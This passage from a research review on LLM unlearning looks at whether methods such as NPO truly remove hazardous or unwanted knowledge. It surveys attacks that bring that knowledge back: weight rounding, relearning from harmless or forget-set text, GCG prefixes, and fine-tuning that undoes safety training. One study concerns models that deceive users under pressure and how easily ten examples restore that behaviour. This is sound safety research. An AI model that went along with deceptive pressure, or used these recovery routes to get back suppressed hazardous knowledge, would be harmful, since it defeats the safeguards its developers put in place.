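| NPO, biology | 44.3 | 42.3 | 28.3 | 32.0 |
| NPO, chemistry | 25.3 | 22.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 34.0 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 39.3 |
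| SimNPO, cybersecurity | 27.0 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 40.3 |
| Gradient ascent, biology | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| MANSU, biology | 43.0 | 39.0 | 61.7 | 58.1 |

Sadhu and colleagues claim in their introduction that every gradient-based method recovers six or seven points in biology after rounding, but their results don't support this. With NPO, Llama lost two points and Qwen gained 3.7. Qwen had scored 80.3% before unlearning, so it regained only a small part of the accuracy it had lost. The largest recovery was in cybersecurity, on Qwen with SimNPO, where rounding restored about half of the lost accuracy. Sadhu and colleagues argue that NPO survives rounding because its frozen reference model keeps the changes small, so the model forgets little. That doesn't fit Llama's fall from 76.3% to 44.3%. They also blame a frozen reference for SimNPO's failures, though SimNPO doesn't have one.

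MANSU first looks for the model's circuit for the forgotten facts, meaning the parts that contribute most to the right answers. It changes only those parts, then enlarges any change that is too small to survive rounding. To check the result, Sadhu and colleagues measure how far the circuit has changed:

$$\mathrm{CAD}=\frac{\sum_{e}|s_e(\theta)-s_e(\theta')|}{\sum_{e}|s_e(\theta)|}$$

where $s_e$ is the contribution of connection $e$ to the right answer, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after unlearning. They read a value near 0 as an intact circuit and a value near 1 as a dismantled one. In biology on Llama, LUNAR scored 0.04, NPO 0.85 and MANSU 1.14. NPO also disturbed activations outside the circuit much more than MANSU did, so they regard its effect as broad damage and not as targeted erasure.

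A model can have a high CAD and still retain the knowledge. On Qwen, MANSU scored 1.09 in biology, but the model answered 61.7% of the questions correctly. The original circuit may have changed greatly while another part of the model took over its function.

Results on the MUSE texts look worse for NPO, but they are hard to interpret. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) compares 4-bit models on questions about the Harry Potter books and the news articles. NPO with a retain term scored 34.2 on the books and 53.7 on the news, compared with 36.8 and 54.4 for models that had never unlearned anything. Rounding may not be the only cause of these high scores, because this version of NPO can leave much of the material in the model even at full precision. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), it scored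 51.4 for reciting the books before any rounding.

Other studies suggest that the outcome depends on the method and on how the developer stores the changes. *DurableUn* (2026) tested unlearning on TOFU with the changes kept in an adapter, a small set of extra weights alongside the main model. Gradient ascent with a retain loss forgot the most, but was also the most fragile under 4-bit rounding. The paper's NPO run had never forgotten the target material, so it can't show whether rounding would have reversed NPO. Merging the adapter into the main weights before rounding also gave different results. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by changing internal representations, reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits on either MUSE or WMDP. A developer who plans to release a 4-bit model should therefore test that version, since a score at full precision may not carry over.

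## Relearning tests

Rewording a question or rounding the weights can only reveal knowledge that a model is still close to using. A relearning test goes further by training the unlearned model a little more and checking what knowledge returns. The choice of training data matters a great deal because fine-tuning can teach a model a few hundred new facts. If a tester retrains the unlearned model on the forgotten questions and answers themselves, it will soon answer them, but so would a model that had never seen them.

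Counting the training steps until recovery only partly solves this. Deeb and Roger point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that a tester who sees accuracy return after fifty steps can't tell whether that is few or many without a comparison. A method that merely slows fine-tuning would also do well on this measure, even if the weights still held all the knowledge.

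### Splitting the facts in two

Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by choosing facts that can't be inferred from one another. For example, knowing when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain doesn't help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out. They divide these facts at random into two sets, T and V, and make the model unlearn both. Then they retrain it on T and test it on V. Retraining on T can't teach the model the facts in V, so if it scores well above guessing on V, its weights must still have held the answers after unlearning. They assume that unlearning tends to suppress both sets in the same way, so retraining that undoes the suppression on T should undo it on V too.

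They also give a definition of complete removal:

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

Here $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ is the weights before unlearning, and $U$ is the unlearning procedure. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The paper's example is the fact that the World Health Organization began in 1948. If it had begun in 1949 instead, the weights after complete removal of that fact should not be predictably different.

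NPO could fail to meet this definition by lowering the right answer's probability too far. Suppose it leaves "1948" with a probability of one in a million and "1949" with one in ten. The model will hardly ever give the right year, but the gap between the two probabilities still reveals which year NPO trained against. One method that Deeb and Roger tested has a similar flaw, because it trains the model on every wrong option for a question and so leaves the right answer as the only option missing from the training data.

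They used four sets of facts, mostly with Llama-3-8B:

| Dataset | Contents | Where the model learned the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the twentieth century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped so that the groups have little in common | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, without near-duplicates or tests of skill | Pretraining |
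| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning |

In each run, T had 628 facts and V had 157. The model unlearned the facts from plain statements, but the retraining and the test used four-option questions. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on the wrong options, and gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain loss), but not NPO.

The main measure is the recovery rate:

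$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T}}$$

Among models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain data, the rate for facts from pretraining was at least 88% with every method.

That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scored 61.6% and regained 81% of the original's accuracy above guessing. If the original scored 50%, it regained 76%. Either way, most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

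Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In tests on the dates of events, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain data fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten dates. Gradient ascent with no retain loss often gave the same result, so the need to preserve other abilities wasn't what kept these methods from removing the facts. NPO is gradient ascent with smaller weights on the updates, so it would be surprising if it removed much more, but this experiment isn't enough to tell.

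The test also needs to detect knowledge that is definitely still there. To check this, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers, which kept the knowledge in place, and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

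Failing to recover facts is weaker evidence than recovering them, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some might not restore the others. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, so Deeb and Roger say it can't show whether a model has lost a general capability such as coding. A tendency to write harmful answers is more like a general capability than a set of independent facts such as dates.

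### When the facts came from fine-tuning

The birthdays were meant to be the cleanest of the four datasets, because nobody can work out one random year from another. In the first version of the paper, retraining recovered them as it did the facts from pretraining. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that a few names had more than one birthday.

When they repaired the dataset and repeated the experiment, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong options fell below 35%. The other three datasets did not have this fault, so their results are unaffected.

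Gradient difference seems to have removed most of what fine-tuning had taught, since a recovery rate just below 35% is about what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would get. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, as the one in the hiding experiment did, a recovery rate of 35% would mean a score of about 34%. Deeb and Roger ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score on V was 31.2%. This is above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because they tried several training settings and kept the highest score.

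Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. Retraining recovered the exact dates of historical events, which are also hard to infer from other facts. This is evidence against another explanation, that random birthdays are easy to remove because they have no connection to anything else the model knows. The hiding experiment shows that retraining can recover birthdays learned in fine-tuning if the layers that hold them are left alone, so the test can detect such facts.

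With only one dataset of this kind, it is hard to say how general the difference is. Even so, the difference makes success on TOFU less reassuring, because the model also learns about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning.

### Relearning from harmless text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could recover forgotten material when retrained on text that doesn't contain it, which they call benign relearning. In one experiment, they made Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on excerpts from which they had removed every sentence with "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after retraining.

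They ran a similar test on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, using TOFU's fictional authors and leaving one book by each author out of the retraining data. After light unlearning, the retrained model produced the missing keywords more than 70% of the time in both experiments. Further unlearning made the keywords harder to recover. More retraining didn't always help, and on TOFU the success rate fell after about 40 steps.

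Hu and colleagues' experiment on WMDP is closer to the concern about weapons. They chose 15 questions that the unlearned models could no longer answer, found public articles on related subjects, and had GPT write paragraphs of general knowledge from them. They checked that these paragraphs didn't directly answer any test question. Then they removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 grade the models' written answers from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after training on the harmless paragraphs.

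NPO did no better. The next table gives the grades for Zephyr-7B when both unlearning and relearning used small adapters. The original model scored 5.92.

| Method | After unlearning | After harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 1 | 5.08 |

Each model regained a little over four-fifths of what it had lost. Hu and colleagues found that unlearning with adapters was especially easy to reverse, so NPO applied to all the weights might be somewhat harder to reverse.

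The grades may exaggerate how much hazardous knowledge returned. In one example, the unlearned Zephyr-7B answered a question about influenza with fragments of words and got a 1. The original model had got an 8, although it began by saying that it couldn't engineer viruses. A model that writes nonsense will get a better grade once it writes sentences about the right subject, and training on clean paragraphs could teach it to do that without restoring any hazardous knowledge. The missing name in the Harry Potter experiment is much better evidence, because fluent writing alone wouldn't produce it.

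Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but not its ability to complete sentences. These two kinds of recovery are not equally dangerous, because someone who needs help with a pathogen would want written instructions.

Hu and colleagues argue that gradient ascent and NPO make each token unlikely but leave the associations between tokens in place, so restoring one part of a forgotten text can bring back the rest. They tested this by making Llama-2-7B memorise lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly. After unlearning, they retrained the model on parts of the lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model began to write "Mark" again, although the retraining data did not contain it.

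Recovery depended on how strong the association had been. The model recovered the pair in 100% of tests when the original lists had contained seven copies of it, 97% with five copies, 23% with three and 0% with one. Retraining on the key word was not enough by itself, because the rest of the text also mattered. English text ending in "Anthony" led to recovery in 100% of tests, while Japanese text with the same ending led to recovery in 9%, no better than gibberish. Lists of women's names led to recovery in 20%, although they were not the names the model had forgotten.

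### Shared topic or shared sentence structure

A text is usually thought to revive forgotten knowledge because it is about the same subject. The BLUR benchmark, by some of the same researchers as *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, supported this explanation. It compared texts closely related to the forgotten subject, texts loosely related to it, and meaningless filler, and found that the model recovered more knowledge from more closely related texts.

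Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (a separate paper from *Position*), found two problems with that comparison. The texts differed in length, so one pass through a longer text gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. They repeated the experiment with gradient ascent and NPO, using the same number of updates for every text and recording the best score during training. The advantage of related text largely disappeared. For Harry Potter, "lorem ipsum" placeholder text produced about as much recovery as passages about Harry.

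Placeholder text contains no information about Harry Potter, so any facts that returned must already have been in the model. But the score measured how closely the wording matched the original model's answers, so a return to normal sentences could also raise it.

Yoon and colleagues' own explanation is that recovery depends more on shared sentence structure. They tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat after making it unlearn ten TOFU authors. The forgotten items of interest were questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. They compared two retraining sets:

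- other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born or what they write;
- questions asking for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

To measure similarity, they used the number of single-character edits $d(s_1,s_2)$ that turn one text into the other:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where $|s|$ is the length of a text. The average similarity to the forgotten items was 0.23 for questions about the same authors and 0.45 for name questions about other authors.

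The table shows how often the models gave the right full name, in per cent. The last column is for a model that had never trained on the ten authors.

| Retraining steps | Unlearned model, same authors | Unlearned model, same form of question | Model without the authors, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 23 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

There were at most ten names to recover, so each counts for at least ten percentage points, but the gap is too large to be noise. NPO and gradient ascent showed the same pattern. Methods that use DPO or teach the model to say "I don't know" were even more fragile, and nearly all the names returned within a few steps.

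Yoon and colleagues argue that the structure matters because unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrasing around a fact. As unlearning went on, they found that prediction loss rose faster on phrases such as "The full name of the author is" than on the names themselves. When they supplied the opening of the answer, the model got about 90% of the names right, even though it no longer produced them when asked normally. This fits the finding that NPO made "the" and "a" less likely while leaving "Snape" and "Harry" almost unchanged. Varying the wording of the questions before unlearning largely prevented the recovery, which also supports the explanation.

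However, the name questions resemble the forgotten ones in both grammar and the kind of answer they require. Retraining on them could teach the model to name authors again, whatever the form of the sentence, and the experiment can't distinguish this effect from that of the shared grammar.

A test on Harry Potter has the same ambiguity. Trivia about Frodo, Sherlock Holmes and other characters restored answers to ten Harry Potter questions, sometimes to the original level or above. Passages about Harry did little, although they contained at least part of the answer to five of the ten questions. The trivia matched the test in both sentence structure and the use of short, direct answers.

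Yoon and colleagues tested whether retraining simply brings back the habit of answering questions, using a biology review from the WMDP forget set. One retraining text copied sentences from the review but replaced the key terms with nonsense, so that enzymes became "caravans". The other used the test's question-and-answer format with unrelated content. The altered review restored much more of the model's original score, and almost all of it after about 24 steps. This is evidence that the recovery was not simply a return of the habit of answering questions. But the test had only five questions, and the altered review still named the enzyme they were about, so it kept some of the original's topic as well as its structure.

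The repaired birthdays are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Deeb and Roger's retraining questions had the same form as their test questions, but retraining did not recover the birthdays after unlearning with gradient difference. Shared structure therefore isn't enough for recovery. It probably helps to undo suppression, which matters only where unlearning has left the fact in place.

### Relearning a way of behaving

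The experiments so far tested whether relearning could recover a fact. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, instead tried to remove a behaviour while keeping the facts. Their models would answer a question correctly when asked plainly, but agree with a wrong answer when instructed to please the user.

To build the forget set, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in a neutral setting but falsely under pressure. Most were trivia, with a smaller share from MASK, a benchmark that gives the model a role with a reason to mislead. The model produced the false answers itself, so the forget set had the main advantage of a fine-tuned copy's answers without needing a copy.

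The comparison covered NPO, DPO, two methods that alter internal activations, and two losses that give the model a new answer to learn. The first loss, counterfactual distillation, trains the model to respond under pressure exactly as it did without pressure. The second, pressure-aware counterfactual training (PACT), uses the same honest answers but adds a short note to the model's reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and declines to give in. PACT also includes retain data with legitimate instructions. The table gives the percentage of new questions on which each of two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models was deceptive.

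| Loss | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 66.6 |
| NPO | 25.0 | 2.5 |
| DPO | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| PACT | 2.5 | 1.0 |

NPO's low rate on QwQ makes it look more effective than it was. Under pressure, the model gave the right answer only 22% of the time, compared with 73% in the neutral setting. It often kept flattering the user and only left out the false claim, which is a natural result of a loss that doesn't specify what to write instead. Counterfactual distillation restored honest answers, but the models became much worse at following ordinary instructions and kept only 2 of 30 secrets they were asked to keep. PACT largely avoided these side effects.

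Tang and Khanna highlight the relearning results for the last two losses. They retrained the models on ten deceptive answers, either from the forget set or to new questions, and tested them on other questions. These results come from an automatic search for the false claim, which gave 71.1% for the original QwQ and 63.1% for the original DeepSeek model.

| Loss and model | Before | Ten examples from the forget set | Ten examples on new questions |
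|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual distillation, QwQ | 1.1 | 65.2 | 78.8 |
| Counterfactual distillation, DeepSeek | 4.9 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| PACT, QwQ | 2.9 | 59.3 | 71.8 |
| PACT, DeepSeek | 6.8 | 78.6 | 77.7 |

Training on ten examples was enough to undo nearly all of the unlearning, even when those examples weren't among the ones the model had unlearned. But not all further training brought deception back, since models that had undergone counterfactual distillation stayed almost as honest after a hundred steps of training on honest answers to related questions.

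To test whether ten examples would make any model deceptive, Tang and Khanna gave the same examples to the original models. The models switched to the false answer on only 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered honestly. Tang and Khanna conclude that the examples mostly revived an old behaviour.

That comparison is not quite fair, because the questions on which a model resists pressure are likely to be the hardest ones to sway it on. However, if the original models also kept giving their earlier false answers, ten examples would take their overall rates to about 84% on QwQ and 75% on the DeepSeek model. After counterfactual distillation and ten examples on new questions, the rates were 79% and 81%. The unlearned and original models therefore end up with roughly the same rates, and little of the unlearning's effect seems to remain.

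The models retained the true answers throughout, so these results don't show that forgotten facts came back. Instead, the models regained a tendency to give a certain kind of answer. A tendency to write harmful answers could return just as easily, whether or not the model still has the dangerous facts.

### What fast recovery can mean

A quick recovery has at least three possible explanations. The weights may still hold the facts. Retraining may have restored the model's tendency to answer, or its ability to write normally. Or the model may have lost the facts and relearned them quickly, using related knowledge that unlearning did not remove. For example, a model that has lost the facts about one virus but retains a great deal about its relatives could relearn the lost facts from very little text.

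Hidden facts and a renewed willingness to answer often both contribute to a model's recovery. If the test asks for something that can't be guessed, such as an invented author's name, a willing model without the fact will still get it wrong. A correct answer must therefore have come from the weights, and willingness explains only why the model gave it. But when the score depends on compliance or fluency, as a jailbreak success rate or GPT-4's grade for a written answer does, willingness alone can raise it.

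As with searches for prompts, the best control is a model that never had the knowledge. Testers would retrain it and the unlearned model on the same data, then test both on facts that the data don't reveal.

| Explanation | Unlearned model | Model that never had the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The weights still hold the facts | Gets many right | Stays near guessing |
| Only willingness or fluency returned | Answers more often, but stays near guessing | The same |
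| Both learn quickly from related facts | Gets many right | Also gets many right |

If the score on the right facts rises much further in the unlearned model than in the comparison model, the difference comes from something that unlearning failed to remove. This may be only a trace of the fact, but it would still make the knowledge easier to recover. The two models should otherwise have much the same knowledge, or the unlearned one could recover faster merely because it has more knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

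Yoon and colleagues ran this control on TOFU's invented authors, and the zeros in the last column of their results rule out quick learning. Since the same retraining sets revived names after NPO, this is good evidence that NPO had hidden some of them. Deeb and Roger ran the control on random birthdays. In both cases, the facts were invented and the models learned them in fine-tuning. For facts from pretraining, Deeb and Roger rely on T and V being independent, which makes quick learning unlikely but doesn't measure it. Hu and colleagues checked their WMDP paragraphs for direct answers, but not for hints that a model could build on.

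No published study appears to have applied this control to NPO trained on harmful answers from a fine-tuned copy. In the nearest experiments, Hu and colleagues tested NPO on hazardous knowledge, but the forget set was academic papers. Yoon and colleagues used this control, but on knowledge about invented authors. Tang and Khanna used the models' own unwanted answers, but these were false statements about harmless facts.

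Repeating the jailbreak experiments after a little retraining wouldn't establish whether NPO had removed the harmful knowledge. Qi and colleagues found that a few steps of fine-tuning can make an ordinary safety-trained model answer most harmful requests, so a similar increase after NPO would mainly show that the model had become willing to answer again. The harmful answers are also unsuitable for splitting into T and V because they share steps and phrasing. A useful test would need a separate set of independent facts, such as the reduced version of WMDP, and a comparison model pretrained on data filtered to remove those facts.

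The fine-tuned copy could also be part of the comparison. It is the original model after training on the seed set, so it shows what that training brings out without unlearning. If the same training made the NPO model as accurate as the copy on the independent facts, NPO would have removed very little of that knowledge. If the NPO model's accuracy stayed close to the filtered model's, that would be much stronger evidence of removal than any jailbreak result can provide.

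## Attempts to make forgetting last

If NPO leaves knowledge in the weights, removing what remains should make the model slower to relearn. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) provides a baseline by comparing relearning after NPO with relearning in a model retrained without the Harry Potter books. The researchers fine-tuned both models on a reserved part of the books and tracked how well each predicted text outside that part. Fine-tuning reversed NPO within ten steps. The retrained model showed no such sudden recovery when fine-tuned on the same text, so the difference must come from something that NPO left behind.

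### Weights whose neighbours have also forgotten

Fine-tuning moves the weights a short way from where unlearning left them. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, therefore looked for weights where the model's near neighbours had forgotten the material too. (The lead researcher is the same as for SimNPO.) They used sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that came from work on helping models generalise:

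$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to the weights, and $\rho$ limits its size. The worst such change is roughly a step of length $\rho$ along the gradient of the NPO loss, which makes the forgotten text more likely again. Each round of training takes that step, computes the NPO gradient at the new position, and applies it to the original weights. Fan and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.01, since 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 hindered forgetting.

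Sharpness-aware training changes when NPO stops suppressing a text. With $\beta=0.1$, a text that has become $10^{20}$ times less likely than it was originally has a weight $W$ of only 0.02, so ordinary NPO has almost stopped suppressing it. Suppose a tiny change to the model's parameters would make the text only $10^5$ times less likely than it was originally. $W$ would then be 0.48, so sharpness-aware training would keep suppressing the text about 24 times as strongly.

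Fan and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with the WMDP biology questions. After unlearning, they retrained the model on a few passages from the forget set. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Method | After unlearning | 20 passages | 40 passages | 60 passages | 20 passages, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with random changes to the weights | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
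| Sharpness-aware NPO | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 |

Other studies put Zephyr-7B's original score between 64% and 67%, so 60 passages reversed nearly all of the drop that NPO had caused. Sixty passages can't contain the answers to most of the roughly 1,270 questions, and repeating the same 20 three times adds no new facts, so most of the recovered answers must still have been in the weights. This is some of the clearest evidence that NPO suppresses facts from pretraining, because earlier tests of such facts mostly used other methods.

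Sharpness-aware NPO helped, but its MMLU score was lower (42% against 44%), and training on 60 passages still restored about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. The theory behind it also assumes a rather weak attacker, whose loss is the NPO loss with its sign reversed, so the attacker's gradient shrinks along with $W$. A real attacker uses the ordinary prediction loss, whose gradient is largest for the least likely tokens.

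The change also made NPO more resistant to Enhanced GCG, which searches for a prefix that draws out the right answers. The attack undid much of the effect of ordinary NPO but none of the effect of sharpness-aware NPO. Fan and colleagues found that ordinary NPO had barely changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of its replies to these prompts. This is odd for a method that acts on the whole text, and it suggests that NPO, too, can have little effect on some parts of a reply.

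### Training against a simulated attacker

Sharpness-aware training considers one small step by an attacker. A more ambitious approach trains a real copy of the model to relearn the material, and uses that copy to decide what to change in the original. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, describe a version that repeats the following steps:

1. Every so often, copy the current model.
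2. Train the copy on the forget set, as an attacker would.
3. Compute the gradient that would make the copy forget again.
4. Apply that gradient to the original model, leaving out changes that would harm its other abilities.

Sondej and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why this might work, though they didn't test it directly. Ordinary unlearning switches off the parts of the model that produce the unwanted text. Those parts then no longer affect the output, so the gradient can't reach them and unlearning stops with their weights intact. The attacker's training switches them on again in the copy, where the gradient can reach them.

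NPO should be especially prone to this problem, because its gradient shrinks as a text becomes less likely. Once the text is unlikely, $r$ is small and training nearly stops, whether the model has lost the knowledge or has learned to block it.

Sondej and colleagues also rescale the unlearning gradient to a fixed size, because they found that it shrank late in training and slowed progress. Rescaling NPO's gradient in the same way would remove much of the slowdown that protects the model from collapse, so the model would need some other protection.

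### Changing only what the model can spare

Their protection is a rule they call disruption masking. For each weight, they compare the unlearning gradient $g_u$ with a running average $g_r$ of the gradient on the retain set:

$$g_{\text{new}}=g_u\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,g_u\,g_r>0\,]$$

The last factor is 1 if the two gradients have the same sign and 0 otherwise, so the weight changes only when the signs agree. A small change should then both help the model forget and slightly improve its predictions on the retain set. Most methods use the retain set to repair damage after it occurs, but this rule is meant to avoid the damage.

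*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report by the same team, gives a simple example of what goes wrong without such care. Training a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris also made it forget, about 75% as strongly, that the capital of Italy is Rome. The effect hardly carried over to languages with other alphabets, so the model seemed mainly to have forgotten what the English word "capital" meant in that context. Retraining it on any other capital could then restore the fact about Paris.

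The ripple effect after Safe Unlearning, in which training on a hundred answers affects many others, is useful for stopping a model from writing harmful answers. It is a concern when the aim is to remove facts, because training may have broken something the facts share and left the facts themselves in the model.

Sondej and colleagues ran hundreds of small experiments before settling on this design. Almost all the methods they tried made the forget set very unlikely, but further training usually restored it at once. They tried to block the attacker's gradients and to cut out individual neurons, but neither approach worked. The final method did about 40% better after relearning than TAR, an earlier method that also uses a simulated attacker, and most of the gain came from disruption masking. However, they had simplified TAR by leaving out its opening step, and their models had only 14 million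 to about a billion parameters.

The result on hazardous biology is less impressive. A reader commenting on the progress report called the fall in WMDP accuracy surprisingly weak, and suspected that this kind of training mainly protects against the attacks simulated during training. The author agreed, and blamed updates that were still not selective enough and training texts that had little overlap with the WMDP questions. A newer version cut accuracy from 40% to 28% without any simulated attacker, which suggests that selectivity matters more than simulating an attacker.

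Slower relearning doesn't show that the knowledge was removed here either. Sondej and colleagues got their best results by changing the layers that can switch neurons off, and they explain that an inactive neuron's weights receive no gradient. That would make ordinary fine-tuning ineffective even if the weights still held the knowledge. They say that finding out would take Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains a model on some facts and tests it on others.

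### Protecting selected attention heads

*A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (Tian and Zhou, AAAI 2026) combines a simulated attack with a choice of where to act. Its method, ALMPU, builds on RMU rather than NPO.

The method first looks for the attention heads (the units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) that matter most for the hazardous text. It freezes the model, attaches adjustable multipliers to every head's output, and trains them to improve predictions on the forget set. It then protects the heads whose multipliers change most by alternating between an RMU step and a simulated attack. The attack leaves the weights alone and searches for numbers to add to those heads' outputs that restore the model's original predictions on hazardous text.

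Tian and Zhou also used Zephyr-7B and the WMDP biology questions. The original model answered 64.6% of them correctly. The table gives accuracy in per cent after retraining on texts from the forget set or on ordinary Wikipedia text.

| Method | After unlearning | 10 forget texts | 20 forget texts | 50 forget texts | 500 Wikipedia texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 30.0 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 60.2 |
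| RMU | 29.1 | 48.4 | 61.8 | 63.9 | 31.5 |
| ALMPU | 29.9 | 33.3 | 45.4 | 57.8 | 31.9 |

In the last column, fine-tuning on 500 Wikipedia texts restored 87% of the accuracy that NPO had removed. These were general articles from a collection that the researchers had also used as retain data, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model hazardous biology. A developer could therefore undo NPO by accident while fine-tuning the model for some other purpose.

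RMU's effect largely survived training on Wikipedia text, but training on twenty forget texts undid most of it. An earlier test had found RMU much easier to reverse, which Tian and Zhou attributed to that test's use of multiple-choice material. Resistance to one kind of training text is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to another.

ALMPU clearly slowed relearning, but 50 texts still restored about 80% of the lost accuracy. Choosing which heads to protect contributed less to this resistance than one would expect from the design. When Tian and Zhou protected every head in the layer instead, accuracy after 50 texts was 56.9%, slightly lower than with the chosen heads. Choosing heads mainly increased how much the model forgot initially.

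### Distillation after unlearning

All these methods start from the weights that hold the knowledge and try to change them enough. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether that can work at all. (They are a different group from the one behind MUSE.)

Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and an identical model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until their predictions hardly differed. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean perfectly. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. They tried ten learning rates and kept the best relearning result, so the gap wasn't due to a poorly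 chosen rate. An arithmetic experiment, in which the model had to forget multiplication and division, gave the same result.

A model can match a retrained model's outputs almost exactly and still hold the knowledge. NPO also works only on outputs, and its target is cruder than a retrained model's predictions, so adjusting its loss seems unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

In the same experiment, a new network with random weights learned to copy the English-only model's predictions, and relearned Korean about as slowly as that model did. This suggested a way to make ordinary unlearning last:

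1. Unlearn the model in the usual way, so that it no longer shows the knowledge.
2. Create a new network of the same design with random weights.
3. Train the new network, the student, to match the unlearned model's predictions on unlabelled pretraining text.

The last step is distillation, a common way to transfer one model's behaviour to another. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\Big\Vert\,\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

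where KL measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's at each position. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so anything that the teacher knows but never shows stays behind.

Lee and colleagues unlearned the teachers with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The last method raised the teacher's average loss per token on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.45, so the teacher's predictions contained almost no information about Korean for a student to learn. The distilled students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. The weakest student came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems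 right and had lost more of its other abilities.

*The cost.* Training a student from scratch takes about as many steps as pretraining. To save some of them, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale (it is unrelated to NPO's $\beta$), and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. With $\alpha=0.6$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. Distillation then repairs the student until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain data. Discarding more of the old weights made the repair take longer and slowed relearning. For Korean the relationship was roughly linear. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to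 80% of the compute.

If NPO-style suppression mostly hid the knowledge and left it intact, a small amount of damage to the right weights should be enough to remove it. This method damages all the weights equally, so it shows that removing the knowledge without knowing where it is takes a lot of retraining, but not how deeply the knowledge is embedded.

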